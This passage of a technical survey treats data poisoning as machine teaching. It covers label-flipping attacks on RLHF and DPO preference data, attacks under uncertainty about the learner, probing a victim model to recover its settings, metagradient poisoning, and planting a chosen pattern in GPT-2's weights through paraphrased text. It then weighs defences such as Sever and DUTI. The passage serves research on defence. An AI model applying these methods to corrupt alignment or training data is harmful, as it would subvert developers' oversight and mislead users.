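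An attacker who can reverse existing labels can do more with each change than one who can only add examples. In logistic regression, reversing a label removes the example's original pull on the weights and adds one in the opposite direction, and the strengths of the two always add up to 1. If the target model misclassifies the example with a margin of −5, reversing its label therefore contributes 5 towards Q, while an added example contributes at most 0.2785. In the data set with 90 positive and 10 negative examples, the attacker can reach a weight of about −2 by reversing 78 labels, whereas adding examples instead would take at least 561.

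*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of attack on RLHF and DPO. The attacker can reverse preference labels but can't change the answers that people compared. The paper formulates finding the minimum-cost attack as a convex optimization problem with linear constraints and derives lower and upper bounds on that cost. It also shows how to reduce the number of flips in any existing label-flipping attack while keeping its effect.

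Such a reduction is possible because different sets of flips can produce the same model. In logistic regression, the labels affect the learned model only through a sum over the examples, in which each example's features are multiplied by its label. Suppose two comparisons that favour the first answer have feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has (1, 1). Reversing the third has the same effect on the sum as reversing the first two, so one flip can replace two. With d features, the attacker has to preserve only d sums, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, the attacker can usually choose from many sets of flips.

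This agrees with the experiments by Kusaka and colleagues, in which the reduction in label flips was especially large when the reward model had few features relative to the size of the data set. An attacker who uses an ordinary label-flipping method may therefore flip far more labels than necessary, and the number of flips in a published attack can overstate how many a victim would have to overlook.

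## What happens when the attacker is wrong about the learner

Most of the attacks so far assume the attacker knows the type of learner, its settings (such as λ) and the clean data. For a neural network, the attacker may also need to know the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The effect of a mistake depends on which of these the attacker gets wrong, and on whether the attacker wants to produce an exact model or only certain decisions.

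### The wrong regularization weight

Zhu and colleagues give an example with ridge regression, in which the teacher wants to teach slope 1 and believes λ is 1. A ridge learner with a single example returns xy/(x² + λ), so the point (1, 2) gives 2/2 = 1, as intended. But if the learner's λ is 2, the same point gives a slope of 2/3, and the label would have to be 3 to give slope 1.

No other finite training set would teach both learners exactly. Each learner returns p/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared x values and p is the sum of the products xy. This equals θ* only if p = θ*(s + λ). For given data and a nonzero target θ*, only one value of λ satisfies this equation.

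The error can still be small. If the attacker plans for λ′ and the victim uses λ, the learned slope is off by θ*(λ′ − λ)/(s + λ). The table shows the slope the victim learns when the target is 1 and λ′ = 1.

| Victim's λ | s = 1 | s = 9 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

An attacker can increase s by adding more examples or using larger inputs, and the victim's clean data also increase it. The earlier victim has ten clean examples at (1, 1). An attacker who wants a slope of 2 and assumes λ is 1 can add one example at x = 1 with the label 14. If λ is actually 2, the slope will be 24/13, or about 1.85. With no clean data, the same mistake would have produced a slope of about 1.33.

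The same obstacle exists for logistic regression, because the data fix the strength of each example's pull at θ*, and the total pull must equal λθ*. With an SVM, the attacker doesn't need to know λ exactly, because an example with a margin of exactly 1 can pull with any strength from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the strength to fit λ. For the target (3, 4), five copies of (0.12, 0.16) with label 1 all have a margin of 1. They teach the target exactly to any SVM that has no bias term and a λ of at most 0.2. An attacker who knows only this upper limit needs five examples, compared with three for an attacker who knows that λ is 0.1. But no finite set works for every λ, because the number of examples needed grows with λ.

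Victims often choose λ by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. If the victim does this after the attack, the poisoned data can change λ. An attacker who calculates λ from the clean data may then get the wrong value, even if they know the victim's whole procedure.

### Planning for several possible learners

An attacker who is unsure of λ can plan for the worst case or for the average. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for each, originally for a teacher who has to give the same lesson to a whole class:

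Worst learner: minimize over D the largest value, over all λ, of TeachingRisk(A_λ(D)) + η · TeachingCost(D)

Average learner: minimize over D ∫ f(λ) TeachingRisk(A_λ(D)) dλ + η · TeachingCost(D)

Here A_λ is the learner with regularization weight λ, and f(λ) is the probability density that the teacher assigns to each value of λ. The same mathematics applies to a single victim whose λ the attacker doesn't know.

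Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, solved the worst case for ridge regression with one feature. The learned slope moves steadily toward zero as λ rises, so the largest error always occurs at the smallest possible value, λ_L, or the largest, λ_U. The best data make the slope too high at λ_L and too low at λ_U by the same amount, which requires

p = 2θ* / (1/(s + λ_L) + 1/(s + λ_U))

Suppose that λ is either 1 or 2, the target is 1 and the attacker uses one example at x = 1. The formula gives the label 2.4. If both values of λ are equally likely and the risk is the squared error, the label that minimizes the average risk is 30/13, or about 2.31. It is lower because the learner with λ = 1 responds more strongly to the label, so lowering the label from 2.4 reduces that learner's overshoot more than it increases the other learner's undershoot.

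| Plan | Label | Slope if λ = 1 | Slope if λ = 2 | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| Assume λ = 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Average case | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.038 |
| Worst case | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.040 |

To reduce the error further, the attacker needs more data. If no x can exceed 1 in size and the squared error must not exceed ε for any λ in the range, Zhu, Liu and Lopes show that the teacher needs

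(λ_U − λ_L)|θ*| / (2√ε) − (λ_L + λ_U)/2

examples, rounded up, and at least one (unless the target is so close to zero that no teaching is necessary). In the example above, that means 4 examples for an error of at most 0.1 and 49 for an error of at most 0.01, whereas one example is enough if the attacker knows λ. The number depends on the range of λ and not on how many values within it are possible. It also depends on the limit on x, since a single example at x = 7 has the same effect on s as 49 examples at x = 1.

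Other differences between learners can be easier to handle. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2019) considers N learners with different starting states and learning rates. A teacher who knows how all of them learn can teach the whole class to accuracy ε using on the order of min(d, N) · log(1/ε) examples, where d is the number of dimensions.

### The wrong algorithm or the wrong clean data

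If the attacker is wrong about the type of learner, the learned parameters can miss the target while the model's decisions stay the same. Three copies of the point (0.1, 0.133…) with label 1 teach the target (3, 4) to an SVM with λ = 0.1. From the same data, a logistic regression with the same λ learns about (1.2, 1.7). This vector has the target's direction but less than half its length, so the model makes the same decisions with less confidence. The topic-model attack, which also worked on a victim who used Gibbs sampling, had a similarly undemanding goal, since it only concerned a word's place in a list.

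An attacker who only adds examples to a convex learner's training set doesn't need the individual clean records. The gradients of the poisoned examples have to cancel the vector ∇L_clean(θ*) + λθ*, which has one number per parameter. An attacker with a random sample from the same source can estimate ∇L_clean(θ*) by multiplying the sample's average gradient at θ* by the number of clean examples.

The effect of an added example depends on both the number of clean examples and their average. With ten clean examples at (1, 1), adding (1, 12) gives a least squares learner the target slope of 2. If the victim actually has twenty such examples, the slope is only 1.52. If there are ten but their labels are 1.2, the slope is 2.18. An attacker who edits existing records needs more information, because the best edits depend on what each record contains.

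*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares several kinds of mistake about the learner, using one model of how it learns. The learner gives every hypothesis an initial score. Whenever a hypothesis misclassifies a training example, the learner multiplies its score by 1 − r, where r is the learning rate. At the end, it picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores.

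Mistakes about the initial scores do limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are all within 50 percent of the true scores, the learner's error is at most three times what the teacher intended. Mistakes about the learning rate, r, can be much worse. If r is 0.5, the teacher needs 10 examples that a rival hypothesis gets wrong to reduce its score to a thousandth of the initial value. A teacher who thinks r is 0.9 stops after 3, when the rival still has an eighth of its initial score, while one who thinks r is 0.1 uses 66.

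Devidze and colleagues prove that in some teaching problems, a teacher that is wrong about the learner's learning rate leaves the learner with an error of at least one half. They also simulated teaching a learner to tell moths from butterflies, using 160 images and 67 hypotheses. Teaching seemed to fail mainly because the teacher stopped at the wrong time, and less because it chose the wrong examples. They suggest watching the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop.

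A teacher who has labels for only a random sample of the items can still keep the learner's error low, but may need many more examples if the sample lacks a few important items. In one illustration, a teacher missing two items needs 6 examples instead of 2. If the teacher is wrong about the features the learner uses, the guarantees are weaker and hold only if small changes in the features alter few predictions.

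Ridge regression's λ is more like the learning rate than the initial scores, because it determines how far one example moves the model. So it is one of the more important things for an attacker to get right, and the attacker can use feedback from the victim to correct a wrong estimate of it.

### What an attacker can learn by probing

Zhu and colleagues call a learner a clear box if the teacher knows it completely, a black box if the teacher knows nothing about how it learns, and a gray box in between. A ridge learner with unknown λ is a gray box, and they suggest that the teacher probe the learner by asking it for predictions.

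For instance, an attacker who wants to teach slope 1 could send the point (1, 2) and ask for the victim's prediction at x = 1. If the answer is 0.67, λ must be 2. A second copy of (1, 2) then gives the slope (2 + 2)/(2 + 2), which is 1. If the answer could be off by 0.05, the attacker would know only that λ is between about 1.8 and 2.2. Asking for the prediction at x = 10, with the same uncertainty, narrows the range to between 1.98 and 2.02.

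This requires a victim whose model retrains on new data and answers queries, as a spam filter might. Each round also gives the victim another chance to notice the attack.

In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher and the learner use different features, and the teacher can't fully observe the learner's model. The teacher can estimate the learner's state by giving it "exams", and can then provably make it converge faster than it would without a teacher. The teacher still has to know the learning algorithm.

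Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, in *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019), assume much less about the learner. Their teacher doesn't know the learner's algorithm or hypothesis space, only that the space contains the target and that the learner agrees with every example it has seen. They prove that a teacher who can't interact with such a learner may have to label every item.

The proof uses learners that apply a threshold to a single feature. With three features, the items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives, and the target labels an item positive if its features are positive. A teacher who knows that the learner uses the second feature needs to show only (2, 1, 3) and its negative. Each feature requires a different pair, so a teacher who doesn't know which one the learner uses must show all six items. For instance, if the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner that uses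 the second feature can set its threshold at 1.5 and misclassify that item.

Interaction reduces this number considerably. After each batch of examples, the learner returns its current classifier, and the teacher tests it on every item. Items that the learner keeps misclassifying gain weight, and the teacher supplies the label of an item once its weight passes a random threshold. The expected number of examples is at most

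(1 + t · log₂(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ)

where t is the size of the smallest teaching set, |X| is the number of items, |H| is the number of hypotheses, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For thresholds on 1,000 items, with t = 2, |H| = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 211. A teacher who knew the hypothesis space would need two. The teacher can't avoid testing or labelling every item, since the learner could be hiding an error on any one of them.

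In an experiment with an SVM on 4,000 artificial points, the method needed 19 examples in five batches. On the MNIST digits, it needed 4,445 of 60,000. The procedure stopped once accuracy was within 0.01 of what a model trained on all the data achieved, so these sets may not reproduce that model exactly.

The assumption that the learner agrees with all its examples fits poisoning poorly, because an attacker usually wants a model that contradicts some of the clean data. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, refine some of these results and also study the case where the target isn't available to the learner. They consider learners that prefer hypotheses close to their current one, and learners that choose at random among the consistent ones.

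### Neural networks and the role of chance

Ridge regression always returns the same model from the same data, but training a neural network usually doesn't, because many different weights can fit the data equally well. Developers typically train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The result depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the victim usually chooses at least the order at random.

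Even linear models can show both effects. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, (1, 1) with label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). For the input (1, −1), the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 1.

If a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each example's label, the order of the examples affects where it ends. The labels 0 and then 2 leave the weight at 1, but 2 and then 0 leave it at 0.5.

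So the learner is now a function A(D, ω) instead of A(D), where ω stands for the starting weights, the order of the training data and any other random choices. An attacker who knows only how the victim draws ω can minimize the average risk by replacing λ with ω in the formula for the average learner. Exact parameters are also a less useful goal, since renumbering a network's hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) describes black-box teaching of neural networks as a long-open challenge, partly because the teacher has no optimal parameters to aim for and has to find a substitute.

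Recent work has made progress by differentiating through the whole training process. The resulting "metagradient" shows how a small change in the training data affects the final model, without the KKT conditions that Mei and Zhu relied on. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom et al., 2025) used it to poison a neural network. The attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and can replace a small share of the examples to make the network as inaccurate as possible on new data. Each step of the search uses new starting weights and a new order of training examples, so the search doesn't depend on one particular ω.

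They call this the first effective attack of its kind, which seems too strong. Lu and colleagues had already done considerable damage to a network with a small share of poisoned images, though those images may have had unrealistic pixel values.

The method also requires a trained model that responds smoothly to changes in the data, because metagradients aren't useful otherwise. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures don't have this property. They first had to modify the procedure, for example by making the network wider and scaling down its outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy. The smoothness of a procedure's response strongly predicted how much damage the metagradients could do. A victim with an ordinary training procedure may therefore be harder to attack this way, even for an attacker who knows everything about it.

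Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) achieved much finer control in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, an older language model, on the paraphrases would give it a chosen property. In one experiment, the property was a 21-by-21-pixel QR code, which appeared in the signs of the changes to 441 of GPT-2's weights. The paraphrasing model wrote the paraphrases with some randomness, so the result didn't depend on one exact set of sentences.

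Here the starting weights were those of the published GPT-2 model, so the attacker knew a large part of ω in advance. The details of training also mattered. In a similar experiment with a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, GPT-2 trained for 96 steps. The version that accounted for all 96 steps produced a perfect picture, but only on a second attempt with a different sample of articles. Versions that accounted for 1 or 8 steps did not produce one.

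The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made an even larger difference. The paraphrases worked when Thrush and colleagues calculated the metagradients for Adam, but not when they calculated them for plain SGD. The SGD version also failed when GPT-2 itself trained with SGD, so a wrong guess about the victim's optimizer doesn't fully explain the failure.

### Full knowledge as a worst case

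Biggio and colleagues defended the assumption of full knowledge as a worst case. This defence is sound for lower bounds, because an attacker who knows everything can submit any training set that a less informed attacker could, and so never needs more examples.

The defence is weaker for attacks computed in practice, because Mei and Zhu's search can stop at a local optimum, as the two-point SVM example showed. A less informed attacker who started elsewhere might do better, so the failure of a fully informed attack doesn't prove that a victim is safe.

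The opposite objection, that assuming full knowledge makes poisoning look easier than it is, holds for attackers who need an exact model. In the ridge regression case above, uncertainty about λ raised the number of examples needed from 1 to 49. For Dasgupta and colleagues' learners, not knowing the features raised it from two to all the items. But many attackers don't need an exact model. An attacker who wants a slope of at least 1 and knows only that λ is at most 2 can always succeed with the single point (1, 3). For some classifiers, as the teaching dimension results showed, an attacker who wants only the decision boundary doesn't need to know λ at all.

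Whether an attacker can realistically have full knowledge of the learner also depends on the victim. Someone who fine-tunes a published model with standard software reveals the starting weights and perhaps most of the settings, while a company that trains its own model on private data reveals much less. Even so, keeping λ secret is weak protection if the attacker can query the model and the victim keeps retraining it. In the ridge example, one accurate answer from the model was enough to recover λ.

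## Whether computing optimal attacks helps a defender

Researchers who compute optimal attacks usually say that they do so to help the victim. Zhu's project page says that machine teaching "quantifies the capability of the adversary, and offers defenses", and Mei and Zhu call the design of defenses their ultimate goal. Their argument has three steps:

1. An optimal attack shows the worst that an attacker can do.
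2. Optimal attacks leave recognizable patterns. In their experiments, the attacks moved one extreme point a long way, raised the frequency of "credit" in legitimate emails, or raised the alcohol content of good wines. The attack on topic models favours documents that are mostly about one topic.
3. Analysts who know these patterns can concentrate on the records that an attacker is most likely to change.

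Zhu and colleagues expect this to "drastically increase the chance" of detecting an attack. Neither paper reports a test of the idea.

### A computed attack is not a bound

If a victim's learner produces the model the attacker wants from poisoned data, the victim is clearly vulnerable. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum. A defender who relied on the search in the two-point SVM example would have wrongly concluded that poisoning could barely change the learned model.

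The first step of the argument holds where the best attack has a formula, as in least squares, or where there is a proven lower bound on the attacker's effort, such as the one from differential privacy. Even then, the bound has to apply to the attacker's actual goal. A defender who increases λ in an SVM raises the number of examples needed to teach exact parameters. But *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) warns that stronger regularization can make a classifier more vulnerable to attacks on its accuracy. A less flexible model can't fit a few poisoned points without also changing its other predictions.

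A defender needs an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive approximate upper bounds on the loss for victims who remove outliers and then train as usual. Each bound comes with a candidate attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows that no attack covered by the bound can do much more. With a simple defense, two image datasets were resilient, but adding 3 percent of poisoned data to a collection of film reviews raised the test error from 12 to 23 percent.

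These bounds are approximate because they assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be similar, and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. They also apply only to the overall loss, so an attacker may be able to change one coefficient, or the prediction for one input, without raising that loss much.

### Where analysts should look

The pattern an attack leaves depends on the effort function the defender assumes. The lake attack with ℓ1 effort changed a single year, while the attack with squared effort changed nearly all of them. An analyst who checks only extreme points could catch the ℓ1 attack but miss the squared-effort one.

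It also depends on the target. A high frequency of "credit" in a legitimate email is suspicious only to someone who already suspects an attack on that word. The spam filter has 57 features, and an attacker could try to raise or lower the weight of any of them. Clean data will contain unusual values for many of these features, so an analyst who investigates every unusual value will spend most of the time on legitimate emails.

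An analyst who can check records against trustworthy originals needs no guidance to catch an attack that alters nearly every record, so guidance helps most when an attack alters only a few. Without originals, small changes spread over many records may all look plausible.

An attacker who expects an inspection can account for it in the framework by excluding records that the analyst is sure to verify from the attack space and assigning more effort to changing records that the analyst may verify. The least squares formulas show how much verification helps the defender. Suppose a victim has many evenly spaced x values, and the attacker wants to flatten the fitted line by changing responses. The minimum ℓ1 effort is |b|S/M, where M is now the distance from the mean to the farthest unverified point. The minimum squared effort is b²S²/Sᵤ, where Sᵤ is the part of the spread S that comes from unverified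 points.

| Records verified | Increase in minimum ℓ1 effort | Increase in minimum squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost 10% | 11% | 37% |
| Random 10% | almost none | 11% |
| Outermost 50% | 100% | 700% |
| Random 50% | almost none | 100% |

Guided inspection is better than random inspection in every case, so the third step of the argument is right in principle. But when an attacker can move to the next record, verifying a tenth of the data raises the minimum ℓ1 effort by only 11 percent. The benefit is much greater when a few records have unusual influence. For example, if one point is ten times as far from the mean as any other, verifying it raises the minimum ℓ1 effort tenfold. Computing the attack therefore helps a defender find out which records are worth verifying and how much protection that provides.

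Many defenders rely on automatic checks instead of analysts. Koh and colleagues tried existing attacks that ignored such checks and found them ineffective against the checks. They also designed attacks that satisfy the constraints of common data-cleaning methods, and these raised the error of classifiers substantially. Zhu and colleagues propose modelling the attacker and the learner as players in a repeated game, in which the learner prepares for future attacks, but they don't work out such a game.

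Defenders can also protect particular predictions instead of looking for suspicious training records. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study attacks on the prediction for one chosen input. They argue that such attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data, so defenders should find and protect the most vulnerable inputs. Their measures of vulnerability use only information about the clean model, and reliably separated easy-to-attack inputs from hard ones in their experiments. They also criticize evaluations that average the success rate over random inputs, because the average hides how well an attack works on the hardest ones. Recent evaluations of defenses seem mostly to concern single predictions or overall accuracy, so there is little direct evidence on how well defenses stop an attacker who wants training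 to produce a particular model.

### Two kinds of robust learning

Mei and Zhu argue that what they call robust learning is "not an appropriate defense" against training-set attacks. Robust learning assumes that the training data are clean and prepares the learner for test inputs that someone may have altered by up to a given distance, usually by minimizing the worst possible test loss. A training-set attack violates that assumption. The method would then guard against further changes to data that are already poisoned, which would probably make the learner's model worse.

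For example, suppose an SVM that tolerates no training errors has negative examples at 1 and positive ones at 5. Its threshold is 3, and a test input at either point can shift by almost 2 without changing its label. If an attacker adds a positive example at 2, the threshold moves to 1.5, which is as far from the false example as from the real negative ones. The SVM then labels every input between 1.5 and 3 as 1, where the clean model gave −1.

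The objection is sound for the cited methods, but it doesn't apply to robust statistics, which has dealt with corrupted samples since John Tukey's work around 1960. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that a single corrupted example can destroy gradient descent's guarantees, and that one remedy is to replace the average gradient at each step with an estimate that outliers can't move far. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) continues this work for an adversary who may replace a fixed share of the training examples.

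Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, give a method that works with most common learners:

1. Train the learner as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the learned model, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores are too high overall, remove some of the highest-scoring examples and start again.

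This can work because of a condition that poisoned examples must satisfy. Without a penalty, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero at the learned model. With one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, the average poisoned gradient must be 100 times as long as the average clean one and point the opposite way. The poisoned gradients then add at least 100 times the square of the average clean gradient's length to the variance in this direction. To keep this contribution below the normal variance σ², the attacker has to choose a target at which the average clean gradient is at most σ/10 long. In general, the limit is σ√r, where r is the number of poisoned examples per clean one.

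The guarantee has the same form. If an adversary can replace a share ε of the examples and the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, then with probability at least 0.9 the method returns a model whose average gradient on the true distribution is at most on the order of σ√ε, apart from the learner's own optimization error. This bound doesn't grow with the number of features. For a convex learner whose parameters have bounded size, it means the loss is close to the lowest possible. Any attack that reaches a distant target with few examples needs large gradients, whatever the attacker's effort function, whereas a moved extreme point is a sign of attack only under some effort functions. Diakonikolas and colleagues arrived at the large-gradient sign through robust statistics, but the teaching condition also leads to it.

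The method was tested against strong recent attacks that only added examples. On Enron emails with 1 percent of the data poisoned, a spam filter trained with the method had a test error of 7.4 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for simpler defenses. The attack still more than doubled the error, which was 3 percent without poisoning. On a drug-design dataset with 10 percent poisoned, the method's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the simpler defenses and 1.23 without poisoning.

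The guarantee doesn't rule out every target model. In the earlier backdoor example, the clean data never contain the trigger, so the average clean gradient at the backdoored model is close to zero. That model therefore satisfies the guarantee as well as the clean one does. The method may still remove the poisoned examples in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Repairing labels with trusted items

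Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, turn the attack problem around. Their method, DUTI, starts with a training set that may contain wrong labels and a few trusted items that experts have verified. There are too few trusted items to train a good model on their own. DUTI looks for the smallest change to the training labels that meets two conditions:

- The model trained on the changed labels predicts the trusted items correctly.
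- It also predicts the changed training labels correctly.

DUTI then flags the items whose labels it changed, and an expert decides whether the original labels were wrong. In terms of the attack framework, the trusted items replace the target model, and the size of the label changes corresponds to the attacker's effort.

The second condition matters because the smallest change that satisfies the first can be the wrong one. Suppose a least squares learner fits a line through the origin to (1, −7), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), where the first label should be 1. The learned slope is 0.73, but the trusted item (5, 5) requires a slope of 1. The smallest change that gives this slope, measured by ℓ1 effort, raises the last label from 4 to 6. This makes a correct label wrong and leaves the first label uncorrected. It also fails the second condition, because the resulting model doesn't predict −7 at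 x = 1 or 6 at x = 4. Only correcting the first label to 1 meets both conditions.

Real data rarely allow perfect agreement, so DUTI minimizes a sum instead:

trusted loss + training loss on the changed labels + γ · average label change, subject to the learner's KKT conditions

The trusted loss weights each trusted item by the expert's confidence in it. For regression, DUTI measures the size of the label changes with the ℓ1 norm, which favours changing few items. For classification, it lets each label become a mixture of classes and flags an item if the original class no longer has the largest share. It computes the gradient with the implicit function theorem, as Mei and Zhu do. The search starts with the largest γ that produces any change and halves it each round until the number of flagged items exceeds what the expert is willing to check. DUTI ranks items higher if it flags them earlier.

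Zhang and colleagues had no datasets with a known history of labelling errors, so they simulated them.

| Data | Training items | Wrong labels | Trusted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Adult incomes | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |
| Points on a sine curve | 100 | 24 | 3 |

For the loans, they trained a classifier on 620 applicants over 25 and counted a label as wrong if it disagreed with that classifier. They did the same for the income data, with a classifier trained on men. For the digits, the wrong labels came from a neural network given heavily blurred images. DUTI found errors more accurately overall than the methods they compared it with, including one that was given the true number of errors of each type in the loan and income data. On the digits, it corrected more than half of the wrong labels within 200 suggestions.

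DUTI's advantage is clearest on the sine curve. The researchers turned one of the curve's peaks upside down and placed the three trusted items near one side of that peak. DUTI flagged points throughout the peak. Two other methods flagged only points near the trusted items and missed half the errors. One was a nearest-neighbour rule, and the other used influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one label affects a prediction.

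These errors were systematic, but nobody had optimized them to resist detection. DUTI changes only labels, whereas the attacks on the wine and spam classifiers changed only features. Zhang and colleagues say that extending DUTI to features is straightforward, but they don't test an extension. DUTI also favors solutions with few changes. This assumes that the attacker made few changes, so it doesn't suit an attack that shifts every response slightly.

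DUTI will flag correct labels if the learner disagrees with a trusted item because it is too simple or too flexible, or has too little data near that item. Trusted items in the wrong places may reveal nothing, so DUTI can miss an attack on one input if none of them is nearby. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested handles only a few thousand training items because it must retrain the learner at every step. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* describes a tool that uses the same idea to spread an expert's corrections from a small trusted set.

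DUTI also depends on no one having tampered with the trusted items. If an attacker controls them, DUTI searches for the label changes that would train the model to give the attacker's answers, and only the expert's review can prevent those changes.

### Learners that know about the teacher

A learner can also take into account that someone chose its data on purpose. Zhu and colleagues return to the ridge teacher who supplies the point (1, 2), wrongly assuming that λ is 1. A learner with λ = 2 can correct the mistake if it has access to the teacher's assumption. It calculates that a learner with λ = 1 would have reached slope 1, then replaces the point with (1, 3), which gives it the same slope.

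This correction would help an attacker as much as it helps a friendly teacher. The earlier attacker wanted a slope of 2 but achieved only 1.85 because of the same mistake about λ. A victim who corrected for that mistake would calculate what a learner with λ = 1 learns from the poisoned data, and would adopt the attacker's slope of exactly 2.

Learners designed for a helpful teacher, such as one that always picks the highest threshold consistent with its training data, also take fewer examples to attack, because an attacker can use the same small teaching sets.

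A suspicious learner could use the same calculation as a warning. It could work out what model the new data would produce under the learning algorithm an attacker probably assumes, and ask an expert whether that model makes sense before adopting it. But the calculation can't show whether the teacher is honest. A surprising model may come from an attack or from a real change in the world, and telling them apart takes evidence that the teacher doesn't control.
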